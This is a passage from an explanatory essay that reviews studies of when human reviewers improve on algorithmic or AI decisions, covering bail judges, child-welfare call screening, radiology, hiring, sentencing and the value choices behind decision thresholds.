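Help from the AI reduced that potential. When people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with a short argument for each, they were right on only 20.6 per cent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, compared with 36.7 per cent without help. The help improved their results on the questions that Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. Giving them the final say would have lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points compared with Sonnet alone.

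In a second kind of help, Google's Gemini broke each question into parts. This led to a similar drop on the questions that Gemini got wrong, but overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, about one percentage point above Gemini alone. With either kind of help, however, people recognised fewer of the unsafe plans, which an organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed. They spotted 89.7 per cent without help, 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's.

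Shi and colleagues caution that they didn't design these comparisons to show cause and effect. They also left out tasks on which AI scored 70 per cent or more in an initial check, so people had more mistakes to find than they would in easier work.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the gap in ability was wider, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini right 68.9 per cent of the time and people 49.9 per cent. The best rule for choosing between their answers reached 69.3 per cent, a gain over the model alone that could be due to chance. On questions where the model had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers made them more accurate when the model was right, but not significantly more accurate when it was wrong.

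The participants in both studies were members of the public whom the researchers recruited online. Experts might catch more.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Experienced people who make real decisions don't always improve on a formula either. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied hiring at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. The firms had introduced a test that rated job applicants, but managers could still hire a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one.

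Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the hiring test more often made worse hires on average, as measured by how long the new workers stayed. If managers had mostly overruled the test because they knew something useful about an applicant, doing so should have led to better hires.

The study doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. Managers chose when to overrule the test, and those who did so frequently may have differed in other ways, such as how well they treated their staff. They may also have cared about qualities other than how long a new hire would stay. Still, these managers were making real hiring decisions as part of their jobs, so bored volunteers and artificial tasks can't explain all of the disappointing results in laboratories.

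### Skilled reviewers and well-chosen cases

An obvious reply to all these averages is that nobody has to employ the average reviewer or send her the average case.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar about his team's study of 227 radiologists. An AI model was better than 78 per cent of them at telling chest X-rays with a disease from those without. Giving radiologists the AI's help did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight. But the effect varied, with what Rajpurkar called "winners and losers". Help was most useful when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure.

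Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and leaving the rest to radiologists, who would see its output only when they are unsure. This is a version of the referral rules in the previous section, and it needs a reliable way to tell whether the AI or the radiologist is more likely to be right on each case.

Using confidence to choose between human and AI answers has proved difficult with language models. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human or AI answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the chosen answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than those of the human or AI alone, whichever was better. Better choices could have raised accuracy by more than ten points, but confidence was too poor a guide to which answer to choose.

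Choosing good reviewers may be easier than choosing good cases, because an organisation can measure a reviewer's record over time by comparing her decisions with the system's on cases where the right answer later became known. Seniority may not be enough to identify good reviewers, since years of experience made no significant difference to physicians' scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

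Review has also done well in some kinds of work. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit, which healthcare professionals rated for medical validity. An estimated 85 per cent of the physician-revised AI drafts scored at least 4, compared with 65 per cent of the texts by physicians alone and 53 per cent of those by AI alone. This was a small study of scenarios at one hospital, but it fits the earlier finding that people and AI do better together when they create something. A physician who revises a draft can keep its good sentences and fix the bad ones, while someone who approves or rejects a claim has to accept or overturn the whole answer.

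People can also contribute without reviewing AI decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that pooled diagnoses from several people and several AI models. The mixed groups were the most accurate because people often knew the right diagnosis when the AI models failed.

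## What must a reviewer know that the system does not?

The physicians in the trials above read the same written cases as the AI, so they could improve on its answers only by reasoning better. At work, a reviewer may also have private information, meaning facts about a case that the system lacks. Most of this information is less decisive than Meehl's broken leg. The most detailed evidence on when it helps comes from a study of bail judges.

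### Sixty-two judges and a risk score

After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case is over. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Under the law there, judges are supposed to release most defendants and consider only the risk that someone will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime while awaiting trial. Angelova and colleagues call either outcome misconduct.

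For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct. The scores came from a simple points system based on facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. The system recommended detention for anyone with the highest score for new crime, about 16 per cent of cases.

The same report contained facts that the scores left out, including whether the defendant was homeless or had a telephone, and a detailed description of the charge. The court officer who prepared the report could also note a threat to a victim or signs of mental illness. Judges generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They released 54 per cent of the people for whom the system recommended detention and detained 12 per cent of those for whom it recommended release.

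### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

Judges differ in how cautious they are as well as in how well they predict misconduct. A judge who releases only the few defendants who look safest may see little misconduct among them even if she is average at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm when it released the same share of defendants as she did.

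Suppose a judge releases 830 of 1,000 defendants. The algorithm's equivalent is to rank the same 1,000 people by risk score and release the 830 with the lowest scores. The comparison is then

Δ = (misconduct rate among the people she released) − (misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would have released)

Δ can differ from zero only if the judge and the algorithm disagree about who is riskier. If it is above zero, her choices were worse than the algorithm's. A judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking but wants to release more people than its designers did gets a Δ of zero, because she and the algorithm would release the same 830 people.

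Judges kept some of those 830 low-scoring defendants in jail for the period, so nobody knows whether they would have turned up in court. Leaving them out would distort the comparison, because judges choose whom to detain.

The court's rota made it possible to get around this, because it assigned judges almost at random among defendants whose cases came up at the same time and place. The judges therefore saw similar people, but some released little more than 70 per cent of them and others more than 95 per cent. If one judge had released everyone below a certain score, misconduct among those people would show how the whole group behaves when free, including those whom stricter judges would have detained.

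Where no judge had released everyone, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released. They drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. The estimated misconduct rate there was 14.7 per cent for all defendants and 13.8 per cent for those the algorithm recommended releasing. They repeated this for many score cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every judge's release rate.

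The method relies on the line continuing in the same direction beyond the most lenient judges. The line only has to extend a short way, because many judges released almost everyone with a low score. The results changed little when Angelova and colleagues stopped the line at the most lenient judge and calculated best and worst cases for the remaining defendants.

### Most overrides made decisions worse

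The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random.

These shares are uncertain. The standard error on the comparison with random release is 14 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 95 per cent. The study also shows how many judges beat the algorithm more clearly than it shows which ones did. The abstract of the paper by Angelova and colleagues, as published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025, repeats the figures of 90 and 10 per cent and the finding that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The 2.4 points and the more exact 70 per cent come from the 2023 working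 paper.

The differences between judges do not seem to be due to luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges who appeared 1 percentage point worse than the algorithm in the earlier half were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

The judges may have had goals other than preventing misconduct. A judge who releases a father so that he can keep his job may have judged his risk correctly. The law in this court rules out such reasons, so the study counts decisions based on them as errors if they lead to more misconduct. Some judges might also care much more about violence than about missed court dates. But when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

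The judges' working conditions limit how far the result applies. They decided quickly, from a few pages, usually without questioning the defendant. A judge who spends half an hour with each defendant might learn more that justifies overriding the system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI advice in pretrial and sentencing decisions and found that the advice had little or no effect on what judges decided. They also called for more research on how judges' individual characteristics affect their response to the advice.

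### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues used a looser group than the top 10 per cent to find out what set the better judges apart. It included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent, so some of them may well have done worse. The group's overall misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the remaining judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

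Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores, and they treated the facts it used in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues checked this by training a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone. If the judges had always followed the model's predictions, the two groups would have had almost identical misconduct rates, slightly higher than the algorithm's. The better group's actual misconduct rate was lower than its predicted decisions would have produced, and the weaker group's was higher. The most likely explanation is that the judges also used information the algorithm did not have, which helped the better group and hurt the weaker one.

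Both groups had the same kind of report but used it differently. The weaker group was more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. It was also more willing to release people with a violent charge or a warning from the court officer, although both did predict misconduct.

Angelova and colleagues also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decide whether to set monetary bail. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. The survey is small, but these answers fit the court records, which show that the better judges were about 10 percentage points less likely to set monetary bail and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions.

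A judge who does not know a defendant's finances does not know whether the bail she sets will release the defendant or keep them in jail. Defendants typically have to put down 10 per cent of the bail amount. If she sets bail at $5,000, a defendant who can pay $500 goes home that evening, while another who poses the same risk but cannot pay stays in jail.

However, the treatment conditions allow another explanation. If drug treatment itself reduces misconduct, a judge who orders it will see less misconduct among the people she releases, even if she is no better at choosing whom to release. The study cannot fully separate the effect of knowing who has a drug problem from the effect of treating it.

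The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events. Sometimes a judge hears the case of a defendant arrested for a killing, rape or other serious violent crime while free awaiting trial. Such a case is almost no evidence about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had made the decision to release. Yet over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the extra detentions were mostly of people the algorithm rated as low-risk. Misconduct among released defendants stayed about the same, so there is no sign that the judges got better at spotting danger.

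### How much one more fact should count

A reviewer who learns something new can use Bayes' rule to work out how far it should move her from the system's estimate. The rule uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 15 per cent risk of misconduct means odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.18. When the judge learns a new fact,

new odds = old odds × (how common the fact is among people who would commit misconduct ÷ how common it is among people who would not)

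Both frequencies have to come from people with the same risk score, or the judge may count something twice. Suppose the algorithm puts a defendant's risk at 15 per cent, and the judge would detain anyone above 40 per cent. The figures in this table are invented.

| What the judge learns | Ratio | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| He has earlier convictions, which the score already weighs correctly | 1 | 15% |
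| He has no telephone number | 1.1 | 16% |
| He has stopped treatment for a serious drug problem | 5 | 47% |
| The same, from a source that is wrong one time in five | 1.9 | 25% |

Only the third fact should change her decision. The missing telephone number is information the algorithm lacks, but it is so weak that it should matter only for someone already very close to her limit. If she gives it as much weight as the drug problem, she will detain a man with a 16 per cent risk.

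The last row shows why the source's reliability matters so much. It assumes that half of the people who would commit misconduct have stopped treatment, compared with a tenth of the others. If the source is wrong about one in five of those who have stopped and one in five of those who have not, it will report that treatment has stopped for 50 per cent of the people who would commit misconduct and 26 per cent of the others. These errors remove most of the fact's value, although the judge may find the report just as alarming.

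Both groups of bail judges double-counted probation and parole. They were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was already on probation or parole than one who was not but had the same risk score, even though the score already reflected that status. Angelova and colleagues concluded that the judges gave it too much weight.

A reviewer's advantage also depends on which version of the system she is reviewing. If information about defendants' mental health or finances reliably improves bail decisions, the city could add it to the algorithm, as Angelova and colleagues suggest. The system can also improve without new data. A more sophisticated algorithm that used the same inputs as the points system beat an estimated 95 per cent of judges, compared with 90 per cent for the original.

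### Seeing the records as well as the score

Sometimes a reviewer has the correct version of data that the system received wrong. The child-welfare call workers, for example, used a tool that sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the database was wrongly returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so the score could omit a family's history that workers could still find in the records.

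Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15 out of 20, workers sent almost 60 per cent for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30 per cent if it was not. The investigations supported their judgment. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

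The study looks back at an unplanned fault, so it cannot show which part of the workers' situation made the difference. They had the call and the records, had time to use them, and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The study raises the question of whether people hired later would do as well.

The tool's lack of explanation may also have helped, because workers saw only a number and had to open the file to learn about a family. If the tool had listed its inputs, workers might have noticed the zeros, but they might also have trusted the list and stopped checking the records.

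A radiologist who sees only the image that the AI analysed is in a weaker position to review its verdict than one who also knows the patient's history. The same shadow on a chest X-ray can mean one thing in a patient with a fever and another in someone who has just had surgery. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz in which AI predictions did not make radiologists more likely to be right on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information, such as the patient's history. If a hospital gives its radiologists the scan and the AI's verdict but no clinical notes, it removes much of the reason for having them review the verdict.

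### Knowing what the decision will change

A risk prediction doesn't measure whether acting on it will help. A child may be in great danger, but if a social worker visited last week and the family already has an open case, another investigation may add little. A visit could matter a great deal for a child with a lower risk score whose mother's violent partner has just moved back in.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a risk score in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide each weekday which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The score ran from 1 to 20 and used past child-welfare records to estimate a child's chance of being removed to foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children, and teams could consult the score for a randomly chosen set of families.

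Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions with an injury, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. Children whose workers tried to see the score while it was temporarily unavailable did no better than the comparison group, which supports the view that the score itself made the difference.

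The teams achieved this without investigating more families or becoming more likely to investigate those with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the new allegation. The teams' notes offer some support, as teams seemed to discuss family structure and recent changes more when they had the score. The gains were also concentrated in complicated cases. Workers also knew which families already had help. Of the children with the highest score, 30 per cent had been through an investigation in the previous year.

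Legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the trial does not show that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have. Grimon and Mills used two indirect methods to estimate what would have happened in such a group, and concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better. That conclusion is less certain than the fall in injuries, because it depends on assumptions about children whom nobody investigated.

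Parole officers may have similar knowledge. In Georgia, a risk score from 1 to 10 recommends how closely to supervise someone after release from prison, and the officer can choose a stricter or more lenient level. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, compared people with scores close to the boundaries between levels, treating the assignment of officers as random. When officers chose stricter supervision than the system recommended, reoffending fell. When they chose more lenient supervision, reoffending did not change significantly.

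Assamidanov and Powell interpret this as evidence that officers notice things the algorithm misses. The people whom officers moved to stricter supervision did average more past convictions for violence (0.49) than those for whom officers followed the recommendation (0.29). But stricter supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone. To show that officers know whom to choose, researchers would have to compare the officers' choices with assigning the same number of extra people to stricter supervision by score or at random, much as the bail study held release rates constant. The result for lenient overrides is more suggestive, since it could mean that officers recognise people who do not need close supervision, but the study may also have been too imprecise to detect some harm.

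### When nobody can say who was right

In decisions that have no correct answer to check against, reviewers often have plenty of information that the system lacks. A university admissions officer reads essays and recommendation letters that a score may leave out, but no later event proves she should have admitted someone else.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that were about equally accurate at predicting admission from past decisions, yet gave different scores to more than 70 per cent of applicants. Admissions officers saw a score from one model, chosen at random. Applicants given the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the two scores were far apart.

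This is reassuring for applicants who don't want their place to depend on which model the university used, but it does not show that the officers used their additional information well. They may have combined the score sensibly with a lot of stronger evidence, or largely ignored the score. Either would produce the same result, and Lee and colleagues chose not to test whether the decisions were right.

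In a trial at Georgia State University, advisers used an algorithm to help decide which students to contact. The researchers estimated that context the algorithm lacked could plausibly explain the choice of student in about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions. This suggests that advisers had something to add, though how much the extra context helped a student depended partly on the adviser's style.

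### Why experience is not enough

The bail study gives little support for choosing reviewers by seniority, as organisations often do on the assumption that senior people will know when the system is wrong. Years of experience made no significant difference to whether a judge was in the better group, and neither did a law degree or a past job as a prosecutor, though with only 62 judges the study could have missed a modest benefit. Police work was the only background that clearly mattered. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, although they presumably knew more about crime than most of their colleagues.

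Medical training doesn't guarantee good overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of doctors who sometimes departed from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences between patients didn't justify most of the departures, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random.

Expertise can still give a reviewer information the system lacks. The emergency physicians in the study by Alur and colleagues could tell apart patients whom the risk score did not distinguish, which a layperson could not have done. The call workers could make sense of hundreds of pieces of administrative data because they had done so for years. But finding a relevant fact is a different skill from knowing how much weight to give it, and the second skill is hard to learn without finding out how earlier decisions turned out.

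Bail judges rarely find out whether their decisions were right. If a judge detains someone who would have come to court, nothing shows that she was wrong. If she releases someone and police arrest him again, the new case generally goes to another judge. She does hear about other judges' worst failures, and the weaker judges responded to those. With so little feedback, it is not surprising that years of experience do not improve judges' predictions.

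Public pressure on reviewers is no substitute for knowledge the system lacks. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before a contested election, then returned to their usual practice afterward. Misconduct hardly changed, so the pressure led judges to follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

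Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the private characteristics of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. None of these studies tested whether that would work. A list of failures would be misleading by itself. If 30 per cent of the people who missed court had no telephone number, a judge would still need to know what share of those who appeared had none. She would also need evidence about the people she detained. This could come from her colleagues' cases, because in a court that assigns cases to judges almost at random, some colleagues will have released people much like those she detained.

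## When should a person decide because the choice is about values?

With better feedback, a bail judge might estimate risk more accurately, but she would still have to decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail. That depends on how bad she thinks each kind of mistake would be.

### From a prediction to a decision

Suppose a child-welfare agency receives a report about a family, and p is the probability that the child is in danger. Let N be the harm of a needless investigation, including the family's distress. Let M be the harm of leaving a child in danger when an investigation would have protected them.

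An investigation is needless only if the child is safe, so its expected harm is (1 − p)N. Leaving the family alone does harm only if the child is in danger, so its expected harm is pM. The agency should investigate if pM is larger than (1 − p)N, which means that

p > N/(N + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on how M compares with N. If a missed danger counts four times as much as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If it counts nine times as much, the threshold is 10 per cent. For a family at 15 per cent, with harm measured in needless investigations, the two weights lead to opposite decisions:

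| Weight on a missed danger | Threshold | Expected harm of investigating | Expected harm of leaving the family alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.85 | 0.60 | Leave alone |
| 9 | 10% | 0.85 | 1.35 | Investigate |

Nobody in this example disputes the prediction of 15 per cent for the family. New evidence might change it to 5 or 40 per cent, where both weights would lead to the same decision, but at 15 per cent someone has to choose between the two weights.

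Anyone who uses a threshold has in effect chosen how many times worse one mistake is than the other, even if they haven't thought about it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The tenant who asked DWP for £400 had a one-in-five chance of being a fraudster. An employee who refuses him is likewise acting as if paying a fraudster were at least four times as bad as leaving an honest man without his rent. She might change her mind if a colleague pointed this out.

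People who seem to disagree about values sometimes disagree about what an action would achieve. If an investigation would protect only half of the children in danger, M is half as large. Someone who would otherwise weigh a missed danger nine times as heavily should then use a threshold of about 18 per cent and not investigate the family whose risk is 15 per cent. Whether investigations protect children is a factual question that evidence can help answer.

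### Judges who were lenient towards the young

In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom its sentencing guidelines would otherwise have recommended jail or prison. The score predicted whether someone would be convicted of another felony within three years. Defendants who scored below a cutoff received a recommendation for a lighter alternative, such as probation. Judges could ignore the recommendation, and *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that fewer than half of these defendants got the alternative.

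Being young added a lot to a defendant's score because young people reoffend more often. Yet judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to give the alternative to jail or prison to defendants under 23 than to older ones with the same score and recommended sentence. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation of judges always following the recommendations, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants'. In reality it rose by about 4.

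Preventing crime is one of several purposes of a sentence. If it were the only one, much of this leniency would look like error. The tool produced no robust fall in reoffending, and Stevenson and Doleac think the judges' reluctance to lock up young people is part of the reason. But courts have long punished young people less severely because they are more impulsive, more easily led and less to blame. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is more likely than a 40-year-old to steal again, and still think he deserves less time in prison for the same theft.

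The judges' motives are inferred from their decisions. Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score from court records and found that it did not help predict when judges would depart from the official one. This gives no sign that the judges estimated risk better. But a judge who underestimated how often young people reoffend would also have been lenient towards them. Prosecutors also influenced many of the sentences through plea agreements.

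The version of the study published in 2024 describes the judges' departures from the recommendations as "suggestive of alternative objectives". It also reports that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young. The judges' discretion therefore led to more incarceration for other defendants.

### A narrower racial gap

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the child-welfare tool whose faulty scores workers often noticed. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The county doesn't let the tool decide alone. Its human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) writes that call workers always have the discretion to treat the score as one part of a wider assessment.

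After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table shows the share of children whose cases were investigated or would have been.

| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
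| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

In the simulation, the agency investigated every child who scored at least 15 out of 20, which meant more investigations for both groups. That increase does not seem to explain the whole difference. The tool flagged the highest-scoring children for investigation by default, and they made up 32.5 per cent of the Black children and 20.8 per cent of the white children. Investigating only them would have left a gap of 11.7 points, even with far fewer investigations than the workers ordered.

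The workers may not have been trying to narrow the racial gap. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by the researchers, describes a worker who checked parents' criminal records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker thought a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". This is mostly a claim about risk, and it could be wrong. If old convictions are more common among the Black parents in these cases, ignoring those convictions would narrow the gap whatever the worker thought about racial fairness.

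*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that workers screening calls to a child abuse hotline investigated Black and white children at different rates even when the algorithm gave them the same score. The study attributed the difference to other features of the cases and to a software fault, so a racial pattern in overrides is weak evidence of what reviewers value.

It is also unclear whether the Allegheny workers gave up any accuracy. The first analysis found the tool alone 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers, but the corrected analysis found the workers 2 points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They also question the measure, because the tool predicts whether a child will be reported again or enter foster care, and the workers had different goals.

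A county deciding whether to adopt such a tool also needs to know how its workers would do without it. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that before the tool was in use, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool. The corrected data that Stapleton and colleagues used show a smaller change over a shorter period, from 7.8 to 7.1 points. In Grimon and Mills's trial, access to a risk score also reduced racial disparities in investigations, mainly among low-risk children.

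A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because if Black children in a county are in danger more often, investigating both groups at the same rate could leave some Black children unprotected. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that needless investigations and missed dangers both became less common for Black and white children, judging by which children later had to leave their homes. It is therefore less likely that narrowing the gap made Black children less safe.

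### Reviewers who bring their own bias

People can use discretion to act on prejudice as well as to show mercy. Among defendants whom Virginia's tool did not recommend for an alternative to jail, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to give one to Black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. That difference is substantial because only 16 per cent of this group received an alternative. Cheng and colleagues report that, in Albright's study of bail hearings, the decisions of judges using an algorithm were more racially unequal than both the algorithm's recommendations and judges' decisions before it was introduced.

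The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 people added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals' pay depended on how well a person they chose had done.

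One group of professionals decided alone. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw grades from an AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed their preference for women but not for Germans. With the discriminatory AI, they favoured men over women and Germans over Italians. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI's grades as the fair AI's, despite the warning.

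The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant had a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, though most of them would have earned more by always following the grades. Their own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. The final decisions therefore combined the AI's bias with theirs.

Choosing between strangers based on six characteristics differs greatly from ordinary recruitment, where an employer meets the applicants and can face a discrimination claim. But in follow-up interviews, some of the professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough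 to prevent discrimination, and recommends giving reviewers such guidance.

Reviewers can also weigh harms to themselves. Many Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. A judge who lets this affect her sentences adds her own career risk to M. Her threshold for prison falls, although the public has no new reason to imprison anyone.

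### Setting the trade-off once

An agency can avoid some of these problems by choosing one threshold for everyone. Suppose two call workers each have 100 families at 12 per cent risk and 100 at 18 per cent. One worker uses a threshold of 10 per cent and investigates all 200 of her families. The other uses 20 per cent and investigates none. Their 200 investigations reach about 30 children in danger. With a shared threshold of 15 per cent, they would still carry out 200 investigations, but all would be of families at 18 per cent risk, and they would reach about 36 children in danger.

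Six children lose protection because the workers disagree, even though each worker applied her own values consistently. A shared threshold also keeps a family's treatment from depending on who answers the phone. If the agency publishes the threshold, voters and affected families can object to it, which they can't do when each worker has her own unstated threshold.

People make many value choices before a reviewer sees any case. When Gaudeul and colleagues removed gender and nationality from their models, accuracy in their tests fell from over 91 per cent to 84.5 per cent. Someone has to decide whether avoiding those characteristics is worth the loss of accuracy, and a recruiter comparing one pair of applicants is badly placed to do so. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that choices about what a system predicts, and where it sets an eligibility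 threshold, already shape which opportunities people can have.

A single threshold is only as good as the reasons for choosing it. Virginia's legislature wanted to free prison beds for violent offenders, so it set a goal of diverting 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and its sentencing commission chose a cutoff to match. The number of available beds is a poor basis for deciding how to weigh a needless prison term against a new crime. The tool also counted youth as a reason for prison, while judges saw it as a reason for leniency. The legislature could have resolved this conflict with a more generous cutoff for defendants under 23. Judges would then not have had to correct for age case by case, and the cutoff would have applied equally to Black and white defendants.

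Some questions of fairness are hard to settle in advance. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a person reviewing a hiring system shouldn't feel bound by the statistical measure of fairness its provider chose, because European discrimination law depends much more on context. An applicant's treatment could satisfy that measure and still be discriminatory.

In Allegheny County, the highest scores lead to an investigation by default, but a supervisor can override the default. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that after the county adopted the tool, the racial gap narrowed mostly among high-risk cases, and workers differed less from one another. These results suggest that a default can make decisions more consistent without removing discretion, although the study did not test the default separately from the score.

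### Mercy and the chance to be heard

Mercy means treating someone less severely than the usual rule would, because of something about that person. A legislature can write a general exception for youth, but it cannot foresee every case that deserves one. Suppose a woman who committed theft has a high risk score, but since her arrest she has become the only carer for her dead sister's children. The judge can accept the score and still think that prison would do unusual harm.

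The formula can account for that harm with a larger N in her case. Other reasons for mercy don't fit the formula. A defendant who stole under pressure from an older brother may deserve a lighter sentence even if prison would certainly prevent another theft. But with p at 100 per cent, the formula results in prison however small M is, because it compares only harms and leaves out what he deserves.

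The objection is that reviewers tend to show mercy to people they find sympathetic. The Virginia judges' treatment of Black defendants shows that this risk is serious. That is a reason to publish the accepted grounds for mercy and check who receives it, but abolishing mercy would also harm people like the sister in this example.

People may also want a hearing for its own sake. A parent under investigation may want to explain events to someone who can understand, ask questions and answer. *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance* includes accountability, empathy and equal treatment in its account of fairness. Ji argues that research on human oversight focuses too much on the professional who uses the system and too little on whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision.

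A reviewer who only reads the file does not meet this claim, even if she decides correctly. One who listens to the person and then upholds the decision may meet it, if what she heard could have changed her mind. An agency therefore can't judge its hearings by how often they lead to overrides. It also doesn't have to hold a hearing in every case. It can let the system decide routine cases and offer a hearing to anyone who asks, which gives reviewers fewer chances to overturn correct decisions.

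### Telling a value judgement from a mistake

If a reviewer can defend any override by appealing to her values, nobody can show that she was wrong. An agency can guard against this by asking for her own estimate of the risk whenever she overrides the recommendation. If the system estimates a family's risk at 15 per cent and she estimates 5, she is making a prediction, and the agency can check her predictions against outcomes in many similar cases. If she accepts the 15 per cent and still leaves the family alone, she should be able to name the harm or principle she thinks matters more.

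A reviewer must have the authority to apply the principle she relies on. The law in the bail study did not allow judges to release a defendant so that he could keep his job. If a county has chosen a 10 per cent threshold, a call worker shouldn't raise it to 20 per cent just because she thinks investigations are generally too intrusive. She could still argue that an investigation would be unusually harmful to one particular family.

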